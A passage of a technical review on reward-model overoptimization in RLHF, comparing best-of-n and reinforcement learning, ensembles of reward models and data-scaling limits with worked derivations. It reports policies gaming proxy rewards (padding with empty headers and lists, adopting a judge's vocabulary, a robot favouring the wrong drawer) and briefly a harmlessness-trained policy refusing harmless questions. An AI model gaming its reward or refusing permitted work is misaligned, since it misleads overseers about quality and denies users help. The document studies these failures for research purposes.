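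The comparison has to be made within prompts. Suppose half the prompts have proxy scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a gold-on-proxy slope of 0.8, and the other half have a standard deviation of 2 and a slope of 0.2. Best-of-4 raises the proxy score by about 1 point on the first half and 2 points on the second, for an average gain of 1.5 proxy points and 0.6 gold points. An ideal KL-penalized policy with the same average proxy gain raises proxy scores by 0.6 and 2.4 points, because its gains scale with the variance of the scores rather than the standard deviation. Its average gold gain is only 0.48 points (derived here). Plotting the averages would therefore show a gap between the two policies even though the relation between gold and proxy scores is the same on every prompt.

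Base samples also become scarce at high scores. If proxy scores are normally distributed, a response at least three standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 740 draws, one at least four above once in 32,000, and one at least five above once in 3.5 million. A policy trained hard enough will write responses that score higher than any in a base sample of practical size, and for these the experimenter has to extrapolate the base curve.

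### Gold against proxy for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues plotted average gold score against average proxy score for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, using proxies of several sizes. The two methods look much more alike on this plot than on one against KL divergence. However, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needs a bigger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n. It later peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n does.

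The proxy's units cannot explain these differences, because both methods optimize against the same proxy and rescaling its scores stretches both curves equally. This comparison has an advantage over the gap between α and the proxy slope, which changed with the rescaling.

If both methods only reweighted responses by score, their curves could differ only because of averaging, as in the example with two kinds of prompt. Averaging could produce some of the early gap. The policy may also have first learned features that raise the proxy score more easily than better quality does. Text-specific noise would instead have put reinforcement learning ahead from the start. Reinforcement learning's higher peak suggests that the policy later wrote good responses that the base policy rarely writes. The paper does not test either explanation. Testing them would require gold scores for individual responses,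 grouped by prompt and proxy score.

As shown earlier, the decline under best-of-n means that gold scores already fall at high proxy scores among the base policy's own responses. The proxies had little training data in that region. They were trained on 90,000 comparisons between policy outputs, or 180,000 responses, of which about 180 would rank in the top 1 in 1,000 for their prompt and only about three in the top 1 in 60,000 (derived here). The extremal account predicts thin coverage where gold scores decline, but this coverage does not rule out heavy-tailed noise, whose largest errors also collect at the highest proxy scores.

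### Supported and unsupported responses

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measures coverage directly. It gives each reward model a second output that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the preference data. A response counts as supported if every token in it has a predicted probability above a small threshold, 1 in 10,000 in the main runs.

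They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against small proxies and kept all the responses it wrote. They paired each response with the initial policy's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy ranked the two in the same order as the gold model. They ran the experiment with three random seeds.

| Run | Accuracy, supported responses | Accuracy, unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
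| First | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| Second | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Third | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Accuracy on supported responses was close to accuracy on the held-out test pairs. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

The researchers did not match the two groups on proxy score, which would normally make the comparison hard to interpret, but here the usual bias probably runs the other way. Under plain noise, the reward model's accuracy at comparing the policy's responses with the initial policy's should rise as the policy's proxy score climbs, as with the 97% in the first table. For plain noise with 75% accuracy to produce accuracies of 58% to 62%, the proxy-score gap between unsupported and initial responses would have to be only about a third of the typical gap between two initial responses (derived here). Such a small gap is unlikely late in a PPO run with a rising proxy score, so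 the drop is decent evidence that the relation between proxy and true reward had changed.

This comparison is weaker evidence that thin coverage caused the errors, because longer responses have more chances to include an unlikely token. If one token in 500 falls below the threshold, 18% of 100-token responses are unsupported, against 63% of 500-token responses (derived here). PPO responses grew toward the maximum length, so the "unsupported" label partly reflects length, and a reward model can be biased toward length even where it has seen many long answers.

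The researchers also tested a training method that gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid it. With this method, gold score kept rising for all three proxy sizes, while most other methods overoptimized. It also kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to decline, so the benefit did not come merely from staying close to the base policy. The method worked with thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million and improved more slowly outside that range.

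Their label-noise experiment gives more direct evidence about the two mechanisms. Flipping labels lowered every method's gold scores, but the method that avoids unsupported tokens still prevented overoptimization. This is consistent with noise lowering gold scores throughout training and poorly covered responses making them fall as optimization continues. However, they reported only training curves. Accuracy on supported and unsupported responses, with and without flips, would show whether the flips added error everywhere or mostly on unsupported responses.

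### New prompts and new kinds of response

"Out of distribution" can refer to new prompts or to new responses. A reward model might be reliable on every kind of answer to cooking questions but unreliable on even ordinary answers to legal ones. Optimization changes only the responses, so error on new prompts does not by itself indicate a Goodhart effect. According to the paper on the support method, a new prompt may have no response on which the reward model is reliable, in which case the method would have no safe response to steer toward.

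In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for each prompt. A cheap language model (GPT-4o mini) checked each response against the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, this proxy judge and a stronger model from another developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. They treated the stronger model's grade as the gold standard.

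An 8-billion-parameter policy was trained on medical prompts and tested on 1,000 others with rubrics written by physicians. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

In this study, "out-of-distribution" refers to the new prompts and rubrics. These stayed the same throughout training, so they cannot explain why the gold score rose and then fell. The policy's responses must have changed. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every response to the science questions reached the length limit. Heavy-tailed noise cannot explain the rise and fall either, because a share of satisfied criteria has a fixed range.

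The study's comparison of policies with nearly equal proxy scores is more useful than the widening gap. Yang and colleagues also trained policies with a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria left out at every step, which makes any single criterion harder to exploit. At step 600, the ordinary policy and the 50% policy met almost the same share of criteria according to the proxy judge, but not according to the gold judge.

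| Benchmark and policy | Proxy judge's pass rate | Gold judge's pass rate | Passed by proxy only | Passed by gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, ordinary | 87.7% | 48.7% | 41.5% | 2.5% |
| Medical, 50% left out | 87.1% | 52.3% | 37.9% | 3.1% |
| Science, ordinary | 89.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% | 0.1% |
| Science, 50% left out | 88.3% | 53.4% | 34.7% | 0.1% |

Policies trained differently thus had gold scores that differed by 3.6 and 7.4 points at equal proxy scores. If both policies had only reweighted the base policy's responses by score, differences this large could have come only from averaging over prompts or from chance. Chance is a concern because nearly every configuration was trained only once.

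The table also shows that the proxy judge checked these responses poorly. It accepted 81% of the criteria that the gold judge rejected for the ordinary medical policy. Its J was 0.14 (derived here), where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect checker scores 1. The same calculation on the base policy's responses would show how much of this weakness training caused.

Fully separating the effect of new prompts from the effect of new responses requires four sets of gold scores, from the base policy and the trained policy on both old and new prompts. Comparing the base policy's curves of gold against proxy score on old and new prompts measures the effect of new prompts. Comparing the two policies at equal proxy score, within each set of prompts, measures the effect of new responses. In the rubric experiments, only the proxy judge scored responses to the training prompts, so it is unclear whether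 gold scores also declined on those prompts. Testing the extremal account also requires a preference dataset whose coverage an experimenter can inspect, which these experiments lack because their judge is a general-purpose language model.

### Errors close to the base policy

Wahi objects that a proxy can be badly wrong close to the base policy. In his example from a production system, a small prompt edit raised the pass rate for one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% because the outputs adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi suggests subtracting the base policy's average error from the optimized policy's to tell whether the proxy was wrong from the start or optimization amplified its errors. The difference is worth reporting, but it also grows under plain noise, so it does not identify the mechanism.

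*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on robots. Its reward model, Robometer, scores a robot's performance from camera images and an instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. Before training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer without completing the task 14.1% of the time.

They predicted the effect of optimization from the initial policy's attempts alone, using the ideal KL-penalized policy described above. Under weak optimization, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. The reward model, Robometer, gave an average reward of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures should therefore both become more common, even though successes score slightly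 higher.

Training against Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is well within the margin of error. A gold curve that counted only successes would have shown no problem at any point in training.

In a second setup, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed random inputs to it. On the drawer task, training could then only change how often the robot used each input, so the reweighting formula applies almost exactly. Across 26 settings, including some on a block-stacking task, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. In one drawer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54, although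 the robot had gained no new inputs to act on.

Luo and colleagues found that, under full training, the predictions gave the right direction for every significant change they checked. They describe the formula as a first-order approximation because training also creates new behaviour. The gap between the reweighted prediction and the measured result is a direct estimate of how much that new behaviour matters.

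It is unclear whether the wrong-drawer error is extremal. One attempt in seven ended that way before training, so the error was not rare for the policy. It may have been rare in Robometer's training data, and Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the preference data came from policies like the one they optimized, so responses that were common for the policy were also common in the data. When a reward model is trained on data from other sources, how well that data covers an output can be unrelated to how far the output is from the base policy.

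The drawer task also shows how an average can hide such an error. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, for wrong-drawer failures. The average was high because most failures were obvious.

### Low average error does not guarantee a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved theorems about this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They study regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. For a given data distribution, a sufficiently small average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward function with that error leads to a high-regret policy. Similar problems remain when the developer penalizes distance from a reference policy.

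A best-of-n example (derived here) shows the mechanism. Suppose gold scores are standard normal and the proxy matches them exactly on 999 responses in 1,000. The remaining one has a gold score of 0, the average, but a proxy score of 5. The average absolute error is only 0.005. With n = 1,000, at least one flawed response appears 63% of the time, and best-of-n nearly always selects one when it does. The selected response therefore has an average gold score of about 1.2, compared with 3.24 for a perfect proxy.

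No response is more than n times as likely under best-of-n as under the base policy, so the average absolute error on the winners is at most n times the average on base samples. Best-of-n on the proxy therefore has an average gold score at most 2n times that base-sample error below best-of-n on gold (derived here). With an average error of 0.005 and n = 4, the loss is at most 0.04. At n = 1,000 the limit is 10, which is too large to be useful.

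In practice, average error may still be a fair guide to robustness within one family of reward models. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 scores. Their proxies shared an architecture and a source of data, so their errors probably fell in similar places. Luo and colleagues compared more varied settings. Across the drawer runs with Robometer, how well it separated successes from wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with the change in those failures, while the difference between the failures' average reward and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy matters most at particular gold ranks.

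### When the gold judge is wrong

All of these comparisons except the robot experiments treat a model's score as the truth, but this gold judge may be unreliable on the unusual responses that optimization produces. Any weakness it shares with the proxy hides part of the harm, as shown earlier. If it has a weakness of its own, such as marking down strange formatting that doesn't affect quality, its scores can fall when people would see no decline. Comparing responses at equal proxy score removes neither problem.

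Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve without making it turn downward. They acknowledge that their result would not hold if the bias changed as the responses changed, which is the more worrying case. They also examined late-stage responses, which contained empty headers and lists. This helps because readers can confirm that those answers are bad without trusting either judge.

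The support experiments also used a proxy trained on the original preference labels, with GPT-4o comparing policies in place of human judges. The PPO policy won 50.8% of comparisons with the initial policy after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158, while the proxy score kept rising. The policy trained to avoid unsupported tokens won 57.5% and then 61.5%. These results agree with the simulated ones, but they are only a partial check because GPT-4o may also misjudge odd responses.

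Human judges can test the relation between proxy and gold rewards directly. For each response from the trained policy, the experimenter finds a base-policy response to the same prompt with nearly the same proxy score, then asks the judges which is better without revealing which policy produced each. If the policy has only reweighted responses by score, both come from the same distribution and each should win half the time (derived here). With 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Judges' errors pull the measured win rate toward 50%, so if they are right 75% of the time, a true win rate of 40% is measured as 45%. The design needs no gold model, but it omits responses that score too high to have a match.

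Using a gold model for most pairs, and people only to correct its average error, does not reduce the number of human labels needed at realistic levels of disagreement. If the gold model and the human judges disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the corrected estimate is no more precise than one based on the same human votes alone (derived here). The labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' study disagreed with the researchers almost that often, so a gold model is unlikely to agree with human judges much more often.

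Human judges can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, which more votes from the same viewpoint would not have exposed. Where the task allows, a physical or formal measurement is better than their judgment. Luo and colleagues moved their policies from simulation to a real robot arm and judged each attempt by how far the drawers had opened. The initial policy failed by opening the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's completion signal.

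## Training several reward models on separate data or seeds

Every comparison so far needs a gold score, a human judgment or a physical measurement for the optimized responses. A developer who has none of these can train a second reward model and use it to score the responses optimized against the first. The second model will not repeat mistakes that were accidents of the first model's training, but it will repeat any that the training procedure makes every time.

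### Shared error and specific error

Write the score that reward model j gives a response as

r̂ⱼ = r + c + uⱼ

Here r is the gold score, c is the shared error, common to all models trained in the same way, and uⱼ is the specific error, which only model j makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this decomposition to analyse panels of reward models.

Best-of-n on model 1 favours responses with high quality, high error shared by both models, and high error specific to model 1. Model 2's score for the winner includes the quality and the shared error but not model 1's specific error, and the gold score includes no error. The drop from model 1's score to model 2's therefore measures how much specific error selection added, and the drop from model 2's score to the gold score measures how much shared error it added.

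The next table applies this to the running example, in which gold and total error are normal with variance 1 and n = 1,000 (derived here).

| Variance of shared error | Variance of specific error | Winner's score from model 1 | Winner's score from model 2 | Winner's gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

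The gold score is the same in every row, so a gold curve would look the same in all three cases. In the last row, model 2 shows the same gain as model 1, even though half of that gain is false.

The share of the gain that also appears in model 2's scores is 50%, 75% and 100% in the three rows. Under normal noise, this share equals the correlation between the two models' scores on base-policy responses and doesn't depend on n (derived here). An experimenter can therefore measure the correlation before optimization and use it to predict model 2's curve.

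Training more reward models cannot replace the gold score. Afrin and Shihab prove that one can move any part of the shared error into the gold score without changing any model's output. In the middle row, the scores would be exactly the same if the gold score had variance 1.5 and the models shared no error, but the winner's true quality would be 3.44 instead of 2.29.

The drop to the gold score, like the gap between proxy and gold, depends on the units of the scores. One solution is to rescale the proxies so that, among base-policy responses, their scores rise on average by one point for each point of gold (derived here). The share of the gain that also appears in model 2's scores needs no rescaling, provided the two reward models have the same spread of scores.

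The distinction between specific and shared error does not correspond to the one between regressional and extremal Goodhart. Specific error acts like noise if its size is the same for all responses, but it produces an extremal effect if it is larger where preference data are sparse. Shared error can be labeler bias that also affects ordinary responses, or a mistake that every model makes when it extrapolates.

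### What the models have in common

Whether an error counts as shared depends on how the experimenter makes the models differ.

| What differs between the models | Errors that become specific | Errors that stay shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Effects of the order of the data and of the initial weights of the scoring layer | Wrong labels, gaps in the data, labelers' biases, habits of the pretrained network |
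| Half of the preference data | Also wrong labels and accidents of which responses each half contains | Gaps common to both halves, labelers' biases, habits of the pretrained network |
| Pretraining seed | Effects of the network's initial weights and of its sample of pretraining text | Wrong labels, gaps in the data, labelers' biases |

Error from label noise, the standard example of a regressional error, is mostly specific to each model when the models learn from separate data, but can be shared when they learn from the same data. Neither of the two main experiments varied both the preference data and the pretraining.

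### Splitting the preference data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their preference data in half and trained a set of reward models on each half. They used PPO to train policies against a model from the first set (the train model) and scored the policies' responses with models from the second set (the test models). The reward models and the policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, all policies trained against a train model with 52 billion parameters, and in the other, each policy trained against a train model of its own size. Before comparing scores, the researchers subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand held-out samples, because the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary.

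The train and test models gave the policy closely matching scores early in training. After about 150,000 training samples, their scores diverged, with the train model scoring the policy higher. Bai and colleagues conclude that the policy had overoptimized against the train model. They add that the experiment is not conclusive, because the two models may fail in the same way.

If the specific error stayed constant in size, the test model's gain should be the same fraction of the train model's gain throughout, so the gap should open from the start. The gap may have opened late because the policy first learned improvements that both models reward and only later learned the quirks of the train model, or because the specific error grew as the responses moved away from the preference data. Plotting the test model's gain as a fraction of the train model's would show whether the fraction changed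 or the early gap was just too small to see.

Bai and colleagues also conclude that larger reward models are more robust, partly because larger test models separated good policies from bad ones more sharply. That is a weak argument, because a less accurate Bradley-Terry model gives scores that lie closer together even if nobody optimizes against it. Comparing their two experiments gives a better argument. Policies trained against a small reward model eventually did poorly according to the test model with 52 billion parameters. The two reward models in that comparison differ in size as well as in data, so the drop reflects, in part, mistakes that all small reward models make.

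Two features of the setup limit how well its results generalize to other language models. Responses were limited to 32 tokens, which left little room for padding. Almost all the preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller policies' responses were already unlike that data at the start of training.

Bai and colleagues later trained a reward model on all their data and had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy trained against it. The reward model's scores predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of this gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the held-out prompts used for scoring. Treating the whole gap as error shared by the reward models would therefore overestimate that error.

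### Changing the random seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue.

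On held-out preference pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Despite their similar accuracy, two of the largest reward models with different pretraining seeds preferred different summaries 22% of the time when Eisenstein and colleagues drew two summaries from the initial policy, and 60% of the time when they drew 16.

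They also measured how other reward models scored the best-of-n winner. The table shows the share of the ranking model's gain over a single draw that also appeared in the other models' scores (calculated here from their average scores). The largest n was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and reward model size | Same pretraining seed, n = 2 | Same pretraining seed, largest n | Different pretraining seed, n = 2 | Different pretraining seed, largest n |
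|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 95% | 94% | 83% | 80% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 93% | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 90% | 89% | 76% | 76% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 93% | 92% | 81% | 78% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 92% | 90% | 82% | 79% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 90% | 89% | 82% | 81% |

For the largest summary models, about 11% of the apparent gain was specific to the fine-tuning seed and another 13% to the pretraining seed. Varying only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have missed more than half of the seed-specific error.

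Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to distribution shift. For best-of-n, the confirmed share in the table hardly changes as n grows, which suggests a simpler explanation. If specific error has a constant size, selection picks up more of it at larger n, but the confirmed share stays constant. If the shift matters, most of it was already present at n = 1, where the policy's samples may differ from the preference data.

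Another check supports the noise explanation. If the scores of two models are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the models agree on which of two responses is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Putting the shares at n = 2 into this formula reproduces the measured agreement to within about half a percentage point in all twelve cases (derived here). This check does not cover rare responses, and testing those would need a much larger n.

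The 76% of the gain that remains under a differently pretrained model is a mixture of quality and shared error. The earlier accuracy formula roughly shows how uncertain the split is (derived here). If the human labels were perfect, 71.4% accuracy would mean that quality accounts for 39% of the gain and shared error for 37%. If 15% of the labels were wrong at random, the figures would be 67% and 9%. The validation pairs also did not come from the policy that best-of-n sampled from, so neither split is reliable.

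### Whether specific error grows

To test whether specific error is larger on optimized responses, an experimenter needs at least three reward models. The experimenter optimizes the policy against model 1 only, then subtracts model 3's score from model 2's on both base-policy and optimized responses. This cancels the gold score and the shared error. If the specific errors are independent noise, selection on model 1 does not change the spread of this difference (derived here), so a wider spread on optimized responses means that specific error depends on the response.

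Correlations between models are less reliable for this purpose because they also fall when the responses become more alike. In the middle row of the first table, two models have a correlation of 0.75 on base-policy responses but 0.37 on best-of-1,000 winners, although their errors have not changed (derived here). Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models rank five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between models fell as training went on, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically narrows a policy's range of outputs, which could also lower the correlation.

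Coste and colleagues provide better evidence. They measured growing disagreement among five reward models as PPO optimized the models' average score. Under normal noise of constant size, selecting on an average doesn't change how far the individual scores lie from it (derived here), so the growth shows that the error specific to each model was not constant. Some of the growth may still have been harmless. If five models all reward a feature but differ in how steeply, their scores spread apart as the policy produces more of it, but they still rank the responses in the same order. Scaling the models beforehand so that their scores on base-policy responses have the same spread would reduce this problem.

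*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) treats a high standard deviation among scores from reward models trained on different data splits or seeds as a sign that a response is out of distribution. The standard deviation has to be compared with a baseline, because noisy labels make reward models disagree on ordinary responses too.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), a partial replication with a newer model, attaches ten scoring layers to one frozen network, Gemma-2B, and compares their scores on the RewardBench benchmark. The scores differ substantially, and not just by a constant offset. Fully separate reward models would probably disagree more, because only the scoring layers differ here. The experiment includes no optimized responses, so it measures only baseline disagreement and cannot show whether disagreement grows with optimization.

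### Shared error and the preference data

When all the models reward the same bad habit, comparing the optimized responses with the preference data can suggest where the habit came from. Eisenstein and colleagues made this comparison for policies they had trained against five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and against the five combined.

On summarization, all the policies learned to write longer summaries and copy more from the original post. Summaries from the policy trained on the combined score roughly doubled in length. In the preference data, preferred summaries were already slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, but optimization pushed lengths far beyond those in the data. Labeler bias and extrapolation error both contributed, and agreement between the reward models could not separate their effects.

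Most of the dialogue policies learned to answer often in lists. About half the answers from the combined-score policy and from three of the five individual policies were lists, compared with about 8% of the preferred responses and 8% of the rejected ones in the data. The data therefore show no overall preference for lists. Lists weren't especially rare either, since each reward model was trained on about 3,500 of them if the training pairs resembled the validation pairs (derived here). The reward models may have learned that lists are good answers to some questions and applied this to questions where they are not. The other two individual policies used lists less often, so the policies did not fully share this tendency.

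Reward models trained on random splits of a dataset share any gap in how people collected the data. For their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed policies what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply looks like. Some of their early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

A reward model from a different source may catch such a mistake. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a held-out reward model penalized them. The drop in score between two such models no longer measures specific error alone, because their labelers may also have wanted different things.

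Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar difference between two judges, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. They measured more overoptimization under reinforcement learning with PaLM 2 as the judge than with the T5 model. The T5 model probably shared some of the proxies' errors, as a gold model with the same training data would.

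### Estimating shared error with an imperfect gold judge

Even independent mistakes by the gold judge can look like shared error. Suppose an experimenter subtracts the judge's score from each of two reward models' scores and computes the covariance of the differences. Afrin and Shihab show that the variance of the judge's noise adds to this estimate, because the same noise is in both differences. In the middle row of the first table, a judge with noise variance 0.5 would make the shared error look twice as large as it is.

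Using two judges with independent errors keeps judge noise from inflating the estimated variance of the reward models' shared error. The experimenter subtracts one judge's score from model 1's score and the other judge's score from model 2's, and the covariance of the remainders then equals the variance of the shared error. Comparing average scores on the best-of-n winner also avoids the problem, because independent judge noise averages out over many prompts (derived here).

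Independent judges are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab found that the rankings of two held-out judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. In another test, four reward models from several families provided only as much independent information as about 1.5 models, which implies an average correlation between their errors of about 0.56 (derived here). Afrin and Shihab measured those errors against a single learned judge, so some of that correlation may come from the judge's own noise.

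## Changing what the reward model was trained on

Retraining a reward model on more comparisons, or on comparisons of a new set of responses, shows whether gaps in its data caused the errors that optimization exploits. The experimenter keeps the share of wrong labels fixed, so any change must come from the amount or source of the data. If the gold score peaks later or higher, the original data had too few comparisons or covered some kinds of response too sparsely. If the peak does not change, the errors probably come from something that extra data cannot fix, such as a bias that all the labelers share.

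### More of the same data, or different data

Adding more comparisons of the same kind averages out wrong labels and slowly adds examples of rare responses. Because this reduces both sources of error, varying the amount of data cannot separate the regressional effect from the extremal one. Adding comparisons between the optimized policy's outputs targets coverage more directly, because those are the responses that optimization produces.

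The way the experimenter pairs the new responses also matters. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the worst one has a base probability of only 2% but the highest proxy score. The table shows how many of 100 new comparisons would pair it with a better response (derived here).

| Where the two responses come from | Useful comparisons out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both from the base policy | 4 |
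| Both from best-of-100 | 23 |
| One from each | 85 |

Best-of-100 picks the worst response 87% of the time, so most pairs of its outputs contain that response twice. Real responses seldom repeat word for word, but a similar problem arises when all of a policy's outputs share a bad feature, because comparing them with one another cannot show that the feature is bad.

Sometimes more data of the same kind does not help. In the curved reward from earlier, gold rises with a feature f up to 1.67 and then falls. If the reward model can only fit a straight line, the best fit to unlimited responses from the base policy still has a slope of 1, so the proxy keeps rising with f. If the training responses instead centre on f = 3, with the same spread, the best line has a slope of −0.8 and would steer the policy back towards lower f (derived here).

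### Two thousand comparisons before anything happens

Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons for a proxy with 12 million parameters, then optimized against it with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n they also tried every combination of data size and proxy size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that threshold, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster, but they did not need much less data to reach the threshold. This last result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so Gao and colleagues say it may be an artifact of their setup.

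They also checked whether the small-data proxies had simply been trained for too few steps. A proxy that guesses at random has a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as the four passes, brought it to 0.655. Gold scores did not improve with the repeated passes but improved substantially with the new data.

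The labels in this sweep contained no mistakes, so the gains did not come from averaging out wrong labels. They could have come from a better estimate of quality on ordinary responses, better coverage of unusual ones, or both. If α reflects noise and β reflects extrapolation, how each changes with extra data could help distinguish these explanations. But Gao and colleagues found that neither coefficient changes as regularly with the amount of data as with the proxy's parameter count, so the fitted coefficients do not show which explanation is right.

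### A limit that depends on the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues supplied a formula for the amount of data. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses relevant. The developer gets M labelled comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the gold scores, and a KL budget of K. Under these assumptions, no method of training or optimization can gain more than

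gold gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The K part is the limit derived earlier for any policy that stays within a given KL divergence. The M part comes from counting responses, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different ones. Because the gold scores are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, so its expected gold score stays at the base policy's average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the top response among the compared responses that suit the prompt, and there are on average at most 2pM of these.

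The rest of the proof bounds the gain from that top response. Let Z be its advantage over the average, or zero if no compared response beats the average. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × gain) over all the relevant compared responses. Averaging over the normal gold scores gives at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t, which Jensen's inequality allows, gives

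average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM) / t + tσ²/2

and choosing t to make the right-hand side as small as possible gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

So extra optimization stops helping once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). The next table is derived here under the assumption that one response in 1,000 is relevant to a given prompt.

| Comparisons M | Largest possible gain, in units of σ | KL budget beyond which the data are the limit | Equivalent n in best-of-n |
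|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.3 | 0.8 nats | 5 |
| 4,800 | 2.2 | 2.4 nats | 28 |
| 38,400 | 3.0 | 4.4 nats | 210 |
| 300,000 | 3.6 | 6.4 nats | 1,600 |

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. The developer chooses about √(2M) responses and compares every pair of them, which reveals their full ranking. This covers far fewer than 2M responses, but the gain falls only by that factor because the logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M.

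The upper limit also holds for noisy labels, since they too carry no information about responses that nobody compared. If labels are drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities and the developer scores each response by its share of wins, the loss from ranking mistakes approaches zero as M grows. However, the proof is so loose that, when the noise scale equals σ, it guarantees a loss below one standard deviation only beyond roughly 10^70 comparisons (derived here). Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the law still holds with noisy labels at realistic sizes.

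### Testing the limit

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n.

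The peak gold score closely followed a + b√(log M). With clean labels, R² was between 0.97 and 0.99 across the three proxy sizes, both for best-of-n and for reweighting the responses as an ideal KL-penalized policy would. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

A plain log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), with an R² of 0.990, because the two functions are nearly linear in each other over this range. Even if the √(log M) law held perfectly, log M would fit ten such points with an R² of 0.998 (derived here). With clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. The experiment establishes that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but it gives only mild support for the square root.

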